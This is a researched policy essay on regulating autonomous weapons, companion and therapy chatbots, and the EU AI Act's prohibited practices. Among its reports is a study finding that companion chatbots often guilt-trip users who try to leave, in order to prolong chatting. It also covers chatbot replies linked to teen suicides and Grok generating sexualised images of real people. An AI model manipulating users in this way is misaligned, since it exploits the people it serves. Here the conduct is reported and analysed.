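The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, and therefore forbid weapons that can't distinguish civilians from combatants. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that machines could not make this distinction because their sensors and vision software were too crude, nobody could define "civilian" precisely enough for a program, and machines lacked the common sense to read a situation.

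The point about vision software is now badly out of date, because current models recognise people and objects in pictures far better than those of 2012. The problem of definition remains, because a person's legal status depends partly on what they are doing. An army may attack a civilian while they are fighting, but not a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Drone video may show a man with a rifle without showing whether he is going to a battle or guarding his goats. A better model can make more use of the context, but it can't recover information that the video doesn't contain.

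Even a small error rate can lead a weapon to attack many civilians when they far outnumber fighters. Suppose a town has 5,000 civilians and 50 fighters, and a drone correctly identifies 99 per cent of each. It will attack about 50 fighters and 50 civilians. A drone that hunts tanks has an easier task, because very few civilian vehicles look like tanks.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gave the main reply in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers, who get frightened, angry and tired, though not perfectly. A robot need not shoot first to protect itself. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin cites an American military survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half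 said civilians deserved dignity and respect.

Soldiers do sometimes set a low standard, and a machine might have done better than the American drone operators in Kabul in August 2021. They followed an aid worker's car for hours, mistook the driver for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

But many of the benefits Arkin describes come from removing the soldier from danger, and a remote-controlled robot does that too. Its operator doesn't need to shoot first and can use the same sensors. Letting the robot choose its own targets helps mainly when the enemy jams the radio link or when a person would be too slow, and neither is a reason to expect fewer civilian deaths. Autonomy also adds two risks. A software fault affects every copy of the weapon, whereas a bad soldier is one person, and a machine will carry out an unlawful order that a soldier might refuse.

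There is little public evidence from battle to settle the matter. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not confirm that the drones had killed anyone. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, but such drones are not yet widespread. Arkin has supported a moratorium until the machines perform at least as well as soldiers. Engineers could end that moratorium by improving the weapons, so it would not satisfy Asaro or Heyns.

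### If the weapons never made mistakes

"Perfect accuracy" could mean that the weapon always recognises a combatant. The discrimination argument then fails, but an attack on a real combatant can still be unlawful. The laws of war include a rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule is separate from the proportionality test that courts apply to police cameras. A drone attack on a correctly identified officer in a crowded market would still have to comply with it, and the rule doesn't specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

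Perfect accuracy could also mean that the weapon makes every legal judgment correctly. Sparrow's argument is then much weaker, because there are no crimes for anyone to answer for, and the commander can answer for the lawful killings. The dignity argument is unaffected because, like Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges, it concerns the basis of the decision, which a higher success rate doesn't change.

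Another objection gets stronger as these weapons become more accurate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch a very large number of them without needing an army to agree. A government that wanted to kill its opponents would find a drone that reliably recognises them more useful than one that often errs. This seems the best argument for prohibiting weapons that work well, though it applies mainly to cheap weapons that target people and hardly at all to a gun mounted on a ship.

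### Ban some and restrict the rest

The ICRC's 2021 position combines prohibition with conditional permission. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright:

- weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- weapons designed or used to attack people

Armies could use other autonomous weapons, but only where no civilians are nearby and with limits on the duration, area and scale of the attack. Targets would also be limited, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

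The Phalanx passes easily because it fires at missiles, close to its own ship, for a few seconds, with a crew at hand. Using the Harpy would be lawful for a short search over a battlefield but much harder to justify for a long search over a city, where its users can't know what will be next to the radar when it strikes. A drone that searches for men with rifles would be illegal no matter how well it worked.

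The ban on targeting people fits the evidence on accuracy, since people are the hardest targets to classify. It is less consistent in respecting dignity, because a weapon that targets a tank can also kill the crew, who get no more human consideration than soldiers targeted outside it. The rule is probably still right, because it blocks the weapons most useful for massacres but leaves armies some of the weapons they want most, which they would need to accept a treaty.

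The ICRC and many governments describe their aim as "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. Putting a person beside the machine isn't enough for meaningful control. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the software misclassified the planes as missiles. The crews operating the batteries had little time and trusted the software.

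In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the phrase "meaningful human control" precise by setting two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, so that it would, for instance, call off an attack if an ambulance arrived. And at least one person involved must understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Under this account, a weapon could be under control without anyone approving each shot, and approval from a tired operator who approves everything would not be enough.

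### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense uses the word "judgment" rather than "control". The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding where to send the weapon and what it may attack, so the directive permits weapons that nobody supervises afterwards.

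Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. They must consider whether the weapon works reliably in realistic conditions, whether operators can understand it, and whether its use would be lawful. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised guns like the Phalanx that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

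The Pentagon's directive is a form of licensing, and its required tests would keep out some bad weapons. It differs from the Red Cross proposal mainly in that it bans no category of weapon. The Pentagon could approve a drone that selects and attacks people, if its officials were satisfied with it. The department that wants the weapon also grants the licence, which is the same weakness as in the Dutch fraud system's steering group. The department can also rewrite the directive at any time. Some AI companies set their own limits on military use, but a treaty would be much harder for one party to change than the directive or a company's limits.

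### The Geneva talks

Attempts to negotiate a treaty on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, including one that banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

On 21 November 2026, members of the UN arms conference agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that members will decide whether the text is legally binding only after it is drafted. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and will recommend in 2028 whether the text should be binding. Its previous task was to agree on the "elements" of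 an instrument, so drafting one is some progress.

| | What the experts would write | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 |
| Decision of November 2026 | A text of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 |

The United States argued, according to 日本時事新聞, that governments could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate also saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High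 Contracting Parties*. The delegate accepted that people must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how.

Existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. But it leaves each government to judge its own weapons, usually in secret, and it has no rule about how long a drone may search for a target or whether it may target people. Governments disagree on those questions, so repeating the general principles won't settle them.

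The wording got weaker at each stage. The December 2025 draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) would have prohibited using a weapon whose effects its users can't anticipate and limit. The ICRC says a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, but the elements the group adopted in September include neither that ban nor one on targeting people. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the same thing happening on the last night in November. At about 2 a.m. the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but by 3:30, after Russia reportedly objected, both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the adopted decision does avoid the word "negotiate".

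A large majority of governments want to go further. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The majority could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty now has more than 160 members, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave it.

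A treaty without the main military powers would face the same pressure, and Russia's neighbours would find it hard to ignore the argument that rivals will build the weapons anyway. Such a treaty could still stop its members from making or selling drones that hunt people. The Red Cross limits would restrict those members less than a complete ban would, because they could keep their missile defences and use autonomous weapons against tanks.

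## Should chatbots be allowed to act as friends or therapists?

People choose to use companion chatbots, and many say the chatbots help them. By contrast, nobody agrees to be the target of a drone, and people scanned by police cameras seldom have a choice. A rule against companion chatbots therefore has to protect people from something they want, which is easier to justify for children than for adults.

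A companion chatbot is one that people talk to for company. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill, describes these programs as simulating human connection. Several features create that impression. The chatbot remembers what the user told it last week. It has a name and a character, which may adapt to the user's tastes. It writes as though it had feelings, and may tell a user that it missed them. Its makers also design it to bring people back, for example by sending notifications.

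Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, exist mainly for companionship, but general assistants have many of the same features. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed killing himself with it, according to his parents' lawsuit. A ban on companion apps would not have covered ChatGPT, and a ban on all chatbots for minors would also take away help with homework. Companies can switch off most of these features individually, and can leave them on for adults, so lawmakers usually write rules about features and ages.

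In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots were incapable of sexual conversation or encouraging self-harm, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Newsom said he was worried that the bill might shut minors out of chatbots altogether. It might have done so, because no company can guarantee what a language model will write.

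### New York bans features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. The state Assembly had passed it unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer under-18s any of the twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature listed in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026):

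- Four concern posing as a person. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user or a position of authority, present personal opinions or emotional appeals, or mislead minors about being a machine.
- Four concern drawing the user in. It may not flatter, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings, put engagement ahead of its safety rules, or use what the user said about their health or private life in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago.
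- Three concern dangerous content: promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help; and sexually explicit material.
- The last is any other feature simulating companionship, or deceiving minors, that the attorney general adds by regulation.

The law covers almost any chatbot that generates its own replies and keeps a conversation going, including ChatGPT. It exempts customer-service bots and research tools only if they can't discuss anything else. Before turning on one of the listed features, a company must establish that the user is an adult. The company can take the user's word only if they say they are a minor. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

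Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Her concern is reasonable, because a pupil who asks which of two opening sentences is better wants an opinion, and "good question" is arguably flattery.

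The memory rule in New York's law has a more serious fault. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Thursday asks about the dose of a painkiller. Read literally, the rule forbids the chatbot to use what she said on Monday. New York should copy the exception in California's law, which also restricts memory but exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

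### California requires precautions, and Illinois requires a human

California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Raine, lets children use companion chatbots under certain conditions. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of the conditions take effect in July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. An independent auditor must check the company's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that, although companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

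Children's accounts start with long-term memory restricted, notifications off, and use limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company must either tell a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It doesn't have to tell the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

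The law also names 14 kinds of behaviour that companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent, including simulated romantic interest and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. New York's law does not include this "reasonable measures" qualification. However, a Californian child harmed by certain violations can sue, whereas New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

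California permits companies to release chatbots without prior approval from any authority, but imposes duties on them. Each company assesses its own product, and the full audit reports are not public. Lawmakers removed from the bill a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors, as well as punitive damages and a yearly public report on the audits (CalMatters, 2026). OpenAI supports the law (Lecher, 2026, in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

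Illinois took a third approach in August 2025 with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI to schedule appointments or keep notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make therapeutic decisions on its own. They must also review any treatment plan it drafts.

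| | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the law protects | Under-18s | Mainly under-18s | Everyone |
| Main condition | No unsafe features | Risk assessment, safeguards and audits | A licensed human conducts therapy |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and harmed children | State professional regulator |
| Highest fine | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | $10,000 per violation |

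The Illinois law exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, so a company that calls its chatbot a general assistant has a good argument that the law doesn't apply, even if thousands of people tell the chatbot about their depression. Strangely, a company that designs a chatbot to treat depression, tests it and advertises it honestly does break the law.

### Do therapy chatbots work?

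The early trials tested chatbots that mostly chose from replies their designers had written. In the first randomised trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who only received information. The group averages differed by about 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Woebot user did better than about 67 per cent of the comparison group. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression and mixed results on anxiety.

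Therabot, built at Dartmouth College, generates its own replies. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. The table gives the average fall in symptom scores after eight weeks. Each condition has its own scale, so the rows aren't comparable.

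| Condition | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Anxiety | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | 10.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

Publicity for the Therabot trial reported that users' depression symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway. People on the waiting list also improved, perhaps because people tend to join a trial when they feel at their worst. Therabot accounts for a little under half of the fall in depression scores, which is still a large effect for a month of chatting.

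A waiting list is a weak comparison for Therabot, because people who get the chatbot expect to feel better and people who are told to wait may be disappointed, so part of the difference may have little to do with the therapy. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for trials against other active treatments, and notes that the people in the eating disorder group did not have an established disorder. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding design in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. But with about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or larger, and the advantage of a specialised chatbot over ChatGPT could easily be smaller.

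The Therabot results also don't apply to the chatbots most people use. More than 70 specialists helped refine Therabot in 100,000 hours of work, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, and staff monitored the conversations during the trial. Character.AI has no such staff monitoring its users' conversations.

### Do companions make people lonelier?

The most serious claims of harm come from lawsuits. Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, and the mother of a Florida boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI over what she called an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot (Fortune, 2025). Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Proving from chat logs what a chatbot wrote to a teenager doesn't prove that the teenager would otherwise have lived.

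OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in any given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With that many users at risk, some would die by suicide after talking to ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them, and a small change in how it replies could prevent or cause many deaths. Lawmakers don't need to know the exact number of deaths before they forbid chatbots to encourage suicide, because the ban would deprive nobody of anything of value.

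The effect on loneliness is harder to assess, because AI companions may relieve it as well as cause it. Many teenagers could be affected either way. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month.

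Even if the regular users turned out to be lonelier than other teenagers, that would be only a correlation. Chatbots may make people lonely, lonely people may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both.

Experiments can separate cause from correlation, but only for what the experimenters assign at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

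The study's most quoted finding is that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because although the study was a randomised trial, participants chose how long to chat. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

In experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, which included people who used no chatbot, a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with another person did, and the benefit recurred each day over a week. So a companion can probably make an adult feel less lonely that day. It is unknown whether it makes a 14-year-old lonelier after two years, and the New York and California laws are mostly about minors. Companies could learn a lot by switching the chatbot's memory or expressions of feeling on for some users and off for others,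 then following both groups for months. They already run similar tests to see what keeps people using a product.

### Manipulation, consent and dependence

The evidence on manipulation is better. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly two-fifths of them, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with adults, such replies increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People often stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

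This is a measured effect of one feature, and New York's ban on emotional appeals covers much of it. A child seems to lose nothing if the chatbot simply says goodbye. Extending the rule to adults also seems justified, since someone who has decided to leave doesn't benefit from being tricked into staying. European law already prohibits some manipulative AI systems for people of any age.

Defenders of companion chatbots reply that users know they are talking to a machine and have agreed to it. This consent covers the conversation better than it covers the attachment, because people don't decide in advance to become attached and are poorly placed to reconsider once they are. In work on Replika cited by the MIT and OpenAI researchers, dependent users often saw the chatbot as having needs and emotions that they had to look after. A rule that stops chatbots from claiming feelings would make this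 less likely, though ELIZA's users in the 1960s became attached to a program that made almost no such claims.

Depending on a companion chatbot is a problem because a company controls it, not because dependence is bad in itself, since people depend on friends and therapists too. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play without warning, and many users grieved as though a partner had changed overnight. The company also has different incentives from a therapist. A good therapist tries to help patients stop needing therapy, whereas a company that sells subscriptions loses money when a customer stops being lonely and cancels.

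### What the restrictions cost

The strongest objection to Illinois's law is that the alternative to a chatbot is often no treatment at all. A successful trial doesn't refute Weizenbaum's view that treatment by a machine would teach patients to see themselves as objects, but that view is a weak reason to stop a depressed adult from using something that might help during six months on a waiting list. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) says the law protects both patients and the jobs of mental health professionals, but protecting jobs is no reason for a patient to go without help.

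People will also keep using general chatbots for therapy. A study by the research organisation RAND, which Yanes also cites, found that 19.2 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Illinois would do better to allow therapy chatbots that have passed a trial and, like medicines, been approved before sale.

New York's restrictions could also deprive children of useful tools. The Business Council, a business lobby, opposed an earlier draft in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that pupils from poorer homes who use AI instead of a private tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew their products. The lobby has an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. A chatbot that acts as a maths tutor might count as claiming a professional relationship, and a company facing $25,000 fines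 may prefer to block teenagers altogether.

American courts could strike down some of these rules on free speech grounds. The trade group NetChoice sued New York in November 2026 over its law on addictive social media feeds, arguing that it violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). That suit doesn't concern the chatbot law, but a similar one could follow. Recent rulings favour the states. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media in June 2026, a decision that Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt attributes to moral panic. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. If it does, New York's ban on opinions looks more vulnerable than California's limits on notifications and hours, because the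 ban restricts what the chatbot may say.

**Adults' freedom and privacy.** New York's law lets adults have a chatbot that calls itself their girlfriend, but they must first prove their age. The Business Council objected that a law meant for children imposes checks on everyone. People may reasonably dislike linking their identity to a service where they discuss sex or depression. To limit the loss of privacy, New York requires companies to delete the data after the check. Until the state's detailed rules take effect, companies must also offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

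California relies mainly on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store passes to the app. This gives the chatbot company much less information, but a child can get round it more easily because the bracket depends on what somebody typed in when they set up the phone. Companies there can also skip the age check and give every user the children's protections, but then adults would get the two-hour daily limit too. Applying the rules on claims of feelings and guilt-tripping farewells to everyone seems better than checking ages, because adults would lose little and nobody would have to show identification. Adults would lose much more if the rules on romance or long-term memory applied to everyone, because many of them want those features.

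## Which AI systems does European law prohibit, and how were they chosen?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, lists prohibited AI practices. The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. In July 2026 the EU added two more, against AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

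The Act's next category after prohibited practices is high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or their right to welfare benefits. These are legal if providers and deployers meet conditions such as managing the risks, checking the data and having people oversee the system. Chatbots and deepfakes must come with a notice that they are AI, and most other systems face no special rules.

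The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it interprets the AI Act's prohibitions in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, since breaking one carries the Act's highest fines. It expects most systems that fall under an exception to a prohibition to count as high-risk instead. The high-risk classification gives people little protection for now, because lawmakers have postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

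The Act doesn't apply to AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't restrict autonomous weapons. Scientific research and laboratory testing before release are also exempt.

### Manipulation, social scores and scraped faces

To apply the ban on **manipulation**, an authority has to show that an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a system can learn it in training.

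The European Commission gives a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam as an example of a deceptive technique. A therapy chatbot that subliminally steers smokers towards quitting falls outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. The ban requires significant harm, which excludes many manipulative practices. New York now forbids chatbots from guilt-tripping minors who try to end a conversation, but this would probably be legal in Europe unless someone showed that staying in the conversation seriously harmed people.

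The ban on **exploiting vulnerabilities** has a similar harm requirement but protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It covers an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, but not ordinary learning games. The European Commission says loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability here because anyone can be lonely, although a system that exploits it might break the ban on manipulation.

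A companion chatbot that acts human to keep people engaged is legal if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence, but one that fosters an unhealthy attachment in children may be illegal. Applying this distinction requires evidence about long-term effects on children, and hardly any exists.

**Social scoring** means rating people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Act prohibits it if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The ban applies to companies as well as governments. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from irrelevant data such as skin colour. *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited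 AI Practices* (2025), by the law firm Covington, includes an example from life insurance. Ordinary credit scoring from relevant financial data is legal but high-risk.

The Dutch fraud-scoring system SyRI might have broken this rule because it combined data from different parts of a person's life, but a court would have to decide whether a possible investigation counts as bad treatment.

The ban on **scraping faces** covers AI tools that build or expand a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. For example, it covers a tool that takes several billion pictures from social media. The ban has no exception for the police. Obeying a website's instructions to automated collectors doesn't make the scraping lawful, and people who post a picture of themselves haven't agreed to be in the database by doing so. According to the law firm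 CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the ban doesn't cover scraping voice samples, or scraping faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people.

Finally, the Act prohibits **biometric categorisation** that uses a person's face or other bodily data to infer their race, politics, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. A social network that guessed users' sexual orientation from their photographs to choose advertisements would break the rule, but an online shop's filter that detects facial features so that customers can preview a product does not. The Act exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired sets of pictures, which lets developers check whether their data represent different groups.

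### Emotion recognition at work and elsewhere

The Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's summary, the European Commission justifies the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and that workers and students have less power than the organisations watching them.

A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track whether its staff are angry, but it may use them on its customers, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. The law firm Wiggin says the call centre may also analyse its staff's emotions if it does so only for training and keeps the results from anyone who decides on promotions.

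The ban is also limited to inferences from biometric data. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives the example of software that infers emotions from the way someone types. Software that infers them from the words of an email seems to fall outside the ban, even if it is just as intrusive. Detecting tiredness isn't covered either, because the Commission treats tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion.

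Neither justification fits the law's distinction very well. If the technology is unreliable, it is unreliable at a border post too, and an asylum seeker has even less power over a border guard than an employee has over a manager. The power argument explains why shops may analyse their customers, who can go elsewhere, but not why police and immigration officers may use emotion recognition under the rules for high-risk systems. A ban on using inferred emotions to make serious decisions about people would fit both justifications better.

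### Crime prediction "based solely" on profiling

The Act prohibits AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling (automatically evaluating a person's characteristics) or on their personality traits. The Bundesnetzagentur's example is police software that predicts riots or terrorism from people's facial features. The ban doesn't cover forecasts of where crimes will happen, predictions about companies, or predictions of administrative offences. It also exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

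The word "solely" makes this ban much weaker than it appears. Police lose nothing useful when software that identifies terrorists by their faces is banned, because it doesn't work. The tools that police and courts want combine personal characteristics with arrests or convictions. The American bail tool COMPAS works this way, and a European version would probably be classed as high-risk rather than prohibited. Yet the main objections to COMPAS, such as its unequal error rates and its reliance on arrest records, apply however many facts it uses.

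Deleting "solely" would create a different problem, because the ban could then cover software that helps detectives sort through real suspects by combining their backgrounds with evidence from the scene. Lawmakers could instead have prohibited particular decisions, such as jailing someone before trial because of a prediction. They would then have had to decide whether courts should use such predictions at all, which the present wording mostly leaves undecided.

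### Live face scanning by the police

The third difficult case is live facial recognition, which the Act calls "real-time remote biometric identification". The prohibition covers only use by the police, or others enforcing the criminal law, in places open to the public. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of police who install mobile cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people. The amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), permits live scanning where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

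- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A search of a railway station for an abducted child could therefore be legal. The country must first pass a law allowing such searches, and the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or independent authority must approve each use, including its duration and area. In an emergency, the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if it is refused.

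This is closer to licensing than prohibition, but it is much stricter than British practice. The stops of registered sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival, for example, would probably be unlawful in the EU, because a routine check on past offenders isn't among the three permitted aims.

The Act is less strict about other face searches. Police may search a database for a face from an old security video, which the Act classes as high-risk, although most of the known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States followed searches of that kind. The distinction fits the lawmakers' stated concern, surveillance of crowds, much better than it fits a concern about arresting the wrong person. The ban also doesn't cover shops and stadiums, which have to comply with data protection law instead.

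The table shows how the same technology can be prohibited or merely high-risk, depending on its use.

| Technology | Prohibited | High-risk, so legal on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | A call centre tracks its employees' anger | A border force analyses migrants' expressions |
| Crime prediction | Police predict terrorism from faces alone | Police assess reoffending using criminal records |
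| Facial recognition | Police routinely scan a mall for wanted people | Police search a database for a face from old footage |

### How nudification apps joined the list

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic picture of them naked. Such apps existed before the AI Act, but none of its original eight prohibitions clearly covered them. The issue became urgent around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok is a general assistant rather than a nudification app, and anyone could request such images in public replies to the victim's own posts.

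The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images such as Grok's. They had to rely on laws other than the AI Act. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch explained in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) that existing rules such as the EU's Digital Services Act mainly deal with how such images spread on platforms. A ban in the AI Act would apply to the tools that make them.

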